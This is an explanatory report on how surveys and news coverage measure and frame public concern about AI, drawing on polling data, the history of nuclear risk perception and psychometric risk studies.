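# Public opinion and media framing of AI risk: why test scores and forecasts do not settle public concern

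## What surveys of concern measure, and the puzzle they pose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field and industry that builds computer systems to do mental work, such as holding a conversation, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Polling organisations regularly ask the public about AI. Researchers in risk perception, communication and political science study the answers, as well as how journalists report on the technology and how campaigners warn of it. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked adults six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the whole series, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the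 exact wording and dates.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew described AI to survey respondents as programs that learn tasks like recognising speech or pictures. By 2026 the leading systems wrote software, made video on request and worked on a problem for hours without help.

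Almost all of the rise in concern came between two consecutive surveys, in December 2022 and summer 2023. The figure has since stayed within two points of its summer 2023 level. Concern did not fall, as it might have if better AI had won people over, or rise steadily, as it might have if fear had kept pace with what AI can do.

Overall concern also stayed flat partly because opposite changes among age groups offset each other. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. McClain and Park emphasize the rise among the young, a majority of whom are now worried for the first time, but the decline in the older group is nearly as large.

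Several terms recur in arguments about what might change these numbers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, on which researchers score and compare AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a related measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, counted in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most human work. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. A *frame* is the angle from which a story presents an issue, including what the problem is, who is to blame and what somebody should do about it. For example, a journalist can present layoffs at a call centre as an unavoidable result of progress, as the employer's choice or as a failure of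 the law without changing the facts.

### How pollsters find their respondents

To measure opinion across a whole country, a pollster needs a *probability sample*, which is chosen at random from the entire population so that statisticians can work out how far the result may be from the truth. Pew draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each address a letter with a small advance reward and recruits the adult in the household whose birthday comes next. Those who agree join a standing panel and receive $5 to $20 per survey.

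According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 10,247 of 11,574 panellists (89%) completed the November 2026 survey, but the response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out of the panel. Pollsters try to make up for the missing people by weighting, which means counting members of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. If people who answer letters from pollsters feel differently about new technology from people of the same age and schooling who don't, the error stays in the result.

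The published margin of error leaves that problem out because it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. For a share near one half, in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. About 95 such samples in 100 will land within that distance of the true figure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on 1,320 adults, for whom the formula gives 2.7 points. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, and the centre reports a "design effect" of 1.67 to account for this. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the published margin of 3.48 points.

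Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The change from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 could therefore be chance alone, but the 14-point jump in 2023 was too large for chance to explain.

An *opt-in panel* is made up of people who signed themselves up. It costs less than a randomly recruited panel, and the pollster weights the answers afterwards, but nobody can say how the volunteers differ from everyone else. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

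### What the wording does

For that reason Roser, who writes for the research publication Our World in Data, left opt-in polls out when comparing recent American surveys. The remaining five were Pew's, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg survey, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an October survey that Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post. Quinnipiac used live interviewers who called random telephone numbers. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The other four compare as follows.

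| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | Harm against good, for society in general | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over the next ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm against good, in their own daily lives | 55% | 34% | Not offered |

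Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, which is Roser's main finding. The size of the lead depends heavily on the form of the question. Concern leads excitement by more than five to one in Pew's figures, while harm leads good by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's. Roser points out that when pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it, which leaves few to give a positive one.

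The explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate it because the four questions also differ in subject (society, the country, one's own day), in time span and in whether they are about feelings or effects. To measure the effect of offering a middle answer, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample the same question, with the middle answer included for only one half.

Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately, and 80% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned while 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have reported both. These respondents might choose a middle answer such as Pew's "equally concerned and excited". That answer describes well enough someone who uses a chatbot to plan lessons and worries about a daughter's job prospects, and a person can consistently feel both.

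A single overall question about AI also combines very different expectations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on thirteen areas of life, some in the spring of 2026 and some in the summer. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one.

Trends also depend on how the question is worded. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, but Pew's series shows no such dip and recovery. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so a good part of the increase may come from people who were previously undecided.

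In 2021, Pew read respondents a definition of AI with mild examples of speech and pictures, but it dropped the definition from later surveys, as Roser also notes. That could have exaggerated the rise in concern if the examples had made AI sound harmless. But the share of concerned people was 37% with the definition and 38% without it thirteen months later, and the jump came only in the survey after that, so the change of wording probably had little effect. Pew also added telephone interviews to its online panel after June 2024, and the figures before and after that change differ by one point.

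People can be somewhat concerned about human extinction even if they think it improbable. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% said somewhat or very. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but even a weak belief could lead someone to give that answer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two polls covered different groups in different months, but the 46-point gap surely comes more from the questions than from the timing.

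In some polls, favorable views of AI outnumber unfavorable ones. RMG Research asked registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. In the results published by Napolitan News Service (2025), 48% said good and 28% said bad in July 2025, but by that December the split had narrowed to 41% and 40%. Naming a product that many people find useful may well draw more favorable answers than asking about AI in general.

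### Concern and salience

All of the questions so far ask about AI directly. They measure *concern*, meaning how worried or excited people say they are about AI when a pollster asks. *Salience* is how high people rank an issue against others, and a person may be very worried about something they rarely think about.

Gallup measures salience by asking Americans every month to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In Gallup's (2026) tables for January to July, "advancement of computers/technology" never exceeded 1%, while between 26% and 32% of people named the government or poor leadership. Some worry about AI may be counted under other categories, such as unemployment, but unemployment never exceeded 3%.

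Jain's poll recorded both whether voters thought extinction likely and whether they ranked AI among their top two issues. Only 6% ranked AI that high. One voter in four thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in the top two. Only about 2% did both.

AI ranks higher among people's concerns when pollsters give them a list that includes it. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears included specific questions about AI for the first time in April 2026, and two of the AI fears entered the top ten. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI will harm the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. Pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate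 change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But an AP-NORC poll before the midterm elections of November 2026 found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported.

These results are compatible. A list reminds people of a worry they hold, while people answering an open question name only what is already on their minds. An issue can also rank ahead of abortion and behind the price of groceries.

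People's opinions about AI appear to be real but not firm, even though the issue has low salience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64. On this scale, 0 means that the first answer gives no clue to the second, and 1 means a perfect match. People who made up an answer each time would score near 0.

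### What it would mean to settle public concern

People who cite test scores or forecasts in arguments about AI do not all hope to settle the same question.

A company may publish good safety test results to reassure people. Pollsters could check whether it succeeded by comparing how worried people were if they had seen the results with how worried they were if they had not.

Opinion polls cannot show whether a danger from AI is real, which is what a researcher tries to do by demonstrating that a model can help with a cyberattack. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents said they were concerned about human survival. That result is not evidence that survival is at stake, and a fall to 10% would not make the systems any safer.

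A campaigner who publicises an early timeline usually wants people to act, by voting on the issue, pressing a representative or accepting the drawbacks of a strict law. Believing in the danger is not enough to make them act, as Jain's voters show, and feeling calm about it does not help. The issue has to become more salient to them. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing Jain's results, worried that this would take a crisis.

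## Nuclear power and the finding that risk figures do not reassure (1969–2008)

Companies that publish safety tests to reassure people are trying what US officials tried with nuclear power half a century ago. The officials paid engineers to estimate how many people reactor accidents would kill, and compared the estimates with deaths from cars, falls and lightning. Psychologists who asked people about their fears found that expected deaths explained only part of those fears. Researchers still use those psychologists' questionnaires to study how people see the risks of AI.

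### Voluntary and imposed risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how much risk a society accepts in return for a technology's benefits, a question other researchers later put as "How safe is safe enough?" His article in *Science*, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, used accident records and spending rather than surveys. Starr assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance by trial and error, and that these records therefore show what people will put up with.

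Starr measured the risk of each activity as deaths per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities, such as skiing or hunting, Starr measured the benefit by how much the average participant spent on them. For imposed ones, which people can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply, Starr used their contribution to average income. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from imposed ones. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could carry about eight times the risk.

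Starr then counted about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of conventional generating capacity and used that rate as a benchmark for nuclear plants. By this reasoning, an engineer who shows that a reactor kills fewer people than a coal plant has mostly shown that the reactor is safe enough.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reexamined Starr's relationships and found that they depended heavily on how one handled the data. A more basic objection is that people may live with a death rate they never agreed to, because nobody told them about the danger or nobody sold a safer product.

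### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by March 1972 the AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chances and consequences of a major reactor accident. About 60 people worked on the estimate over three years. By the time they finished, Congress had split the AEC, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

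No commercial reactor in the United States had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity, so the team could not count past accidents. Instead it used fault trees, diagrams that trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling system fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 100,000 years. The analyst repeats this for every route to a meltdown and adds up the results. The method underestimates the risk if the analyst misses a route, or if one event, such as a fire, disables the pipe and its backup together.

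In the executive summary, Rasmussen's team put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year with 100 plants running, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 10,000 for falls and 1 in 2 million for lightning. One chart plotted the 100 plants alongside earthquakes and meteors. The comparisons covered only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, which the team expected to be too few to stand out from the normal rate. The team said it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable and that a broader part of society should decide.

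Supporters of nuclear power used the figures as if they had settled that question. Morris Udall, the Democratic congressman who asked for a review, said on public television that they had helped pass a law limiting how much companies must pay after a nuclear accident. A committee under the physicist Harold Lewis then spent a year reviewing the study. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the committee had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had put the risk too high or too low, but was sure that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The committee praised the method and said that the executive summary misrepresented the report.

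The NRC accepted the criticism on 18 January 1979 and said it no longer regarded the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff to send out the study only with Lewis's review attached. On the same television programme, Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that nobody could now rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he added that this might not be true. John Taylor of the reactor maker Westinghouse answered that the industry relied on design standards and backup systems, and that no nuclear accident at a power plant had killed anyone in more than twenty years.

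Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident revived interest in Rasmussen's study, which had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, as the agency's historian recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. The official inquiries called for more use of the study's method. Regulators then used risk estimates mainly to find weak points in plants, and less to persuade the public that reactors were safe.

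These events are weak evidence of how risk figures affect public opinion. Nobody compared people who had seen the table with people who had not, and the regulator had withdrawn its support for the headline number, which people had good reason to distrust in 1975.

### What people mean by risk

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the Oregon psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly. They gave questionnaires to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. The questionnaires covered 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to swimming and home appliances. Some participants rated each item's benefit and others rated its risk of death, giving 10 to the lowest item and scaling the rest in proportion. They also said how much safer or riskier each item could acceptably be.

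Participants then rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, who used the same scales again, give their wording, which comes down to these questions:

- Do people face the risk voluntarily?
- Is death immediate or delayed?
- Do the people exposed know the risk?
- Does science know it?
- Can the person exposed control it?
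- Is it new or old?
- Does it kill people one at a time or in large numbers?
- Can people think about it calmly, or do they dread it?
- How fatal are the consequences?

Participants' judgments of acceptable risk showed the same double standard Starr had found for voluntary and imposed risks, but other qualities, such as control and familiarity, also mattered.

The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard nine scores, then looked for scales that rose and fell together. Hazards that scored high for dread, for example, also tended to score high for killing many people at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces each group of related scales with one combined score, or factor. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between the 30 items. Their now standard names come from larger studies, which Slovic (1987) summarised in *Perception of Risk* with a map of 81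 hazards based on 18 qualities. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines being new, unobservable, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Researchers call this approach the *psychometric paradigm*. It explains perceived risk by a hazard's rated qualities rather than by expected deaths alone.

Nuclear power scored extremely high on the dread factor and fairly high on the unknown factor, while bicycles and swimming pools scored low on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

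Slovic also published rankings of the 30 items by different groups. The experts were 15 people from around the United States who worked in risk assessment. In the table, 1 is the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |
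| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |

The experts' ratings followed annual deaths closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. For the lay groups the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6, so deaths mattered to them too, but less. Mistaken estimates of deaths did not fully explain the difference. Participants in the Oregon group's research expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list, but many expected tens of thousands of deaths in an especially bad year. A table of average annual risk therefore roughly matched what these people already believed, and left out the possibility of disaster that worried them.

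However, the evidence for a gap between lay people and experts comes from only fifteen experts. That is too few to represent a profession, and few people are expert in both X-rays and handguns. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the studies that compare experts with the public and found little solid evidence that the two groups judge risk differently.

Scholars also disagree over whether governments should defer to the public's broader idea of risk. Slovic saw "wisdom as well as error" in it, since fairness, consent and the chance of catastrophe are reasonable things to care about. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein answered that many lay judgments come from quick impressions rather than considered values. On this view, a government that spends money on dreaded hazards when common ones kill more people will let people die whom it could have saved. The answer depends largely on which qualities of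 a hazard people are reacting to, since dislike of an imposed risk looks like a value, while fear based on novelty may fade with experience.

### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised the most persistent objection to the psychometric paradigm. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg argued that the model looked strong mainly because researchers had averaged people's answers before fitting it. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between people and leaves the differences between hazards, which are large when the list runs from bicycles to nuclear weapons. The psychometric scales accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how much risk individuals saw. General attitude to the technology, sensitivity to risk of any kind and specific fears explained more. In other work, Sjöberg found that believing a technology interferes with nature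 also mattered.

Defenders reply that the paradigm was meant to explain why a society treats one hazard differently from another, and that averages are the right data for that. Marris and colleagues (1997) had already surveyed residents of Norwich, England, and found the familiar pattern in the averages but wide differences between people. Both sides can be right, since the paradigm can help explain why people want stricter rules for reactors than for X-ray machines but does not explain well why two neighbours disagree about reactors.

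Recent work supports the model's ability to explain average ratings but raises doubts about its two factors, dread and "unknown". Hussain and colleagues collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk and found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk. But most of the variation among the scales lay along a single dimension close to dread, and "unknown" did not emerge as a clear second factor. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, a study of American views of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, control and voluntariness formed a third factor for half of the topics.

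A hazard's place on the map can also change. In the original research, people rated vaccination as little dreaded and well known. *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines* (Wong and Yang, 2023) reports that by 2016 Americans rated it as more dreaded and less well known. Vaccination was not a new or mysterious technology by then, so ratings of "unknown" must partly reflect what people hear and whom they believe.

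### How a small accident can have large effects

The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, and Slovic expected few or no later cancer deaths from it. Yet it brought stricter regulation, higher costs and stronger opposition to reactors around the world. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this kind of mismatch between harm and response by borrowing the idea of amplification from communications engineering.

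They treat an event as the source of a signal that passes through a series of stations, including scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups, and friends and family. Each station selects some of the information, strengthens or weakens it, and adds an interpretation. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts and dramatic images all tend to strengthen the signal. People may respond by boycotting a product, suing a company or demanding a law, and the effects spread from one firm to its whole industry and sometimes to other technologies. Signals about serious risks can also be weakened. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer, gets little attention for the number of people it kills.

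An accident can also matter as a warning. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm if everyone understands how it happened, but a minor accident in a system that few people understand may suggest that its operators do not understand it either.

Renn and colleagues (1992) tested the theory of social amplification of risk on 128 hazardous events in the United States. The number of people exposed affected public reaction more than the number killed or injured. This fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that people reasonably worry about near misses. Critics have objected that the word "amplification" implies a true level of risk that society distorts, and that almost any public reaction can be described afterwards as amplified or weakened. Kasperson's group denied that expert estimates are a neutral baseline. The theory remains more useful for describing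 how a scare developed than for predicting new ones.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the deficit model

According to the *deficit model*, people fear a technology because they lack knowledge about it, so information will reassure them. The sociologist Brian Wynne tested this against the experience of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the hills where they grazed their flocks.

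British ministers said at first that there was no cause for concern. In June they banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected area, expecting the ban to last three weeks. Government scientists thought caesium levels in the sheep would soon fall, because clay soils bind caesium, so plants take up less of it. But the Cumbrian hills are largely acid peat, where plants go on absorbing caesium and sheep go on eating it. The government extended the ban and lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

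*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) reports Wynne's interviews with the farmers. Scientists had set up an experiment with sheep in fenced plots and later abandoned it, after farmers had warned them that hill sheep do badly in enclosures. Many farmers also suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire had released radioactivity in 1957. Scientists told them that the caesium had the chemical signature of Chernobyl, then accepted that about half of it came from other sources, including that fire and nuclear weapons tests. The farmers understood the official information but doubted it because of how the officials had behaved, and because the scientists had been certain and wrong about matters that farmers knew well.

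Wynne's case shows that distrust can come from knowing more about an institution's record, but not how common this is. He studied one community with an unusual history, and the farmers still depended on official measurements to sell their sheep.

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis, Tabourazi and colleagues (2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys carried out in 40 countries since 1989 and compared people's scores on science quizzes with their attitudes to science. After allowing for differences such as age and education, they found a correlation of about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for well under 1% of the differences in attitude. The correlation varied little between countries and more between fields of science.

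People who know more science like it slightly more, so the deficit model is not entirely wrong. But the relationship is far too weak for lack of knowledge to be the main reason people worry. The quizzes tested school science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and most of the surveys recorded attitudes at one point in time, so they cannot show what would happen if a person learned more about a particular technology.

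### The same methods applied to AI

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024; journal version 2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do or become in the next ten years. The respondents came from an opt-in panel and matched the population on several traits. Each person judged 15 statements chosen at random, so about 230 people judged each one. They rated how likely, risky and useful each outcome was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 0 is neutral and 100 is the maximum.

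Average perceived risk was 35 points above neutral, benefit 5 points below and overall value 20 points below. Misuse by criminals had the highest risk score (+68), followed by AI that monitors people's private lives. Medical diagnosis scored highest for usefulness (+32). Respondents were most confident that AI would drive cars autonomously.

Respondents tended to rate riskier statements as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52. Researchers have found the same pattern with nuclear power and genetically modified food. Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variation in average value, with benefit carrying somewhat more weight. Sjöberg's objection applies to that figure because it comes from averages. Respondents also answered the questions about each statement one after another, so many may have given much the same answer twice.

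How likely people thought a development was had almost no relationship to how positively they rated it (0.05). The list mixed welcome and unwelcome developments, and some of each seemed likely, which makes the weak relationship less surprising. The result does not show that people would stay calm if they learned that an outcome they feared had become more likely.

Age and gender together explained only about 4% of the differences between people in perceived risk. Older Germans saw slightly more risk than younger ones. Older Americans did too in Pew's 2023 survey, but not in its 2026 survey. People who felt readier to use AI saw slightly less risk, although later surveys give some reason to doubt that knowing more about AI lowers concern.

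In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues used the dread and unknown scales, which Brauner and colleagues did not. They recruited 300 Italian workers online in April 2025, about half of whom worked in information technology. Participants rated seven digital hazards on seven-point scales, and three of the hazards show the pattern.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
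|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, scored highest of the seven items on "unknown", by almost a full point. Even the participants with the highest self-rated expertise in cybersecurity found it the least familiar. But only internet browsing had a lower overall risk score. The comparison somewhat favored generative AI, because several other items on the list were crimes, while the researchers described generative AI as a tool for making content.

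For generative AI, the correlation between a person's dread score and overall risk score was 0.47. Dread therefore explained 22% of the variation in overall risk scores, which is close to Sjöberg's figure for individuals. The "unknown" score had almost no correlation with overall risk (−0.05), so people in this sample who found AI unfamiliar did not see it as any riskier. If the same holds more widely, explaining how AI works will reduce concern less than giving people more control over it or reducing the harm it could do.

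Brauner's group also used its method in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), where academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The specialists in the 1970s comparison were experts in measuring risk, whereas these experts were judging their own field, so they know more about it and have more reason to think well of it.

Researchers know much less about where such views come from. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences on perceived risk. The review found no systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

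## Robot stories, early news coverage and the first national surveys (2015–2022)

Americans were wary of AI before most of them knew much about it. In spring 2015, the Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned a random sample of 1,005 adults, and 30% had never heard the term. Interviewers described AI as computers' ability to think and make decisions much as people do, then asked how it would affect society if scientists managed to build it. Another pollster, Cambridge Reports, had asked in 1987 about the harm and good AI might do. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated the questions in late January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

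| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | No figure | 72% | 73% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | No figure | 44% | 55% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | No figure | 12% | 35% |

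Between 2015 and 2023, the share of respondents who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, while answers on harm and jobs barely changed. Worry that AI threatens human existence rose by more than chance would explain, but two polls eight years apart cannot show whether it climbed slowly or jumped in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

People who had heard more were less worried on some questions. In 2015, 51% of those who had heard nothing about recent developments expected more harm than good, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. That fits the deficit model, but only about 120 people had heard a lot. They were also better educated than the rest, so education may explain the gap. How much people had heard made no substantial difference to their views on the threat to human existence.

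Researchers have little else from this period to check these polls against. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) covers 251 studies of public attitudes, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024.

### Hopeful newspapers and a wary public

One possible source of the worry is the press. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected everything The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million articles. They pulled out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and chose from a list any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better health care or humans losing control of AI.

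AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after interest in the field collapsed in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about jobs and hopes for health care also increased sharply in the later years. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

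The trend in fears about losing control of AI is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one of three workers marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on military uses of AI. About a fifth of the paragraphs marked by at least one worker did not express that concern, but requiring two workers to agree would have missed about two-fifths of the paragraphs that did. Such errors probably affected every decade, so they are unlikely to have created the rise, though a handful of them could change the figure in years with few AI articles. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where fears about loss of control followed a similar trend.

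"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" relies on newspaper articles, which are a poor stand-in for public perception. In 2015 the New York Times was still printing more hopeful articles about AI than fearful ones, but in that year's Monmouth poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good outnumbered those who expected the opposite by nearly four to one. The newspaper's overall tone cannot account for this pessimism. Americans may have remembered the frightening stories better, or got their ideas elsewhere.

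The worries are older still. Fast and Horvitz read the surviving short summaries of articles from 1956 to 1986. In the 1950s, "robot" mostly meant a missile. The first article about AI taking jobs and the first report of a robot killing a factory worker appeared in the early 1980s.

British news coverage of AI was friendlier to the industry than public opinion would suggest. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI stories in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets focused more on economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets focused more on ethics and discrimination.

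Brennen and Nielsen concluded that journalists often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do and presented AI as a private business matter in which governments had little part. This is a frame in the sense used here because it implies who should act. They did not study readers, so their work doesn't show whether the frame reassured people or made them feel they had no say.

### Scary robots

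*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 British people from an online market-research panel, weighted to match the population. About 85% had heard of AI, and 622 people described it as they would to a friend. Of these, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed a fear instead of explaining AI, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

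The researchers then gave everyone a definition and eight scenarios, four they considered hopes and four they considered fears. People rated each scenario from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and separately rated how likely it was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, or as likely on the second rating.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
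|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Medicine advances until we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| We rely on machines too much, and they replace people | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
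| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Two of the scenarios presented as hopes, the perfect friend and smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited. The replacement scenario combined jobs, relationships and socialising, which the researchers admit was an oversight, so the 51% does not measure worry about jobs alone.

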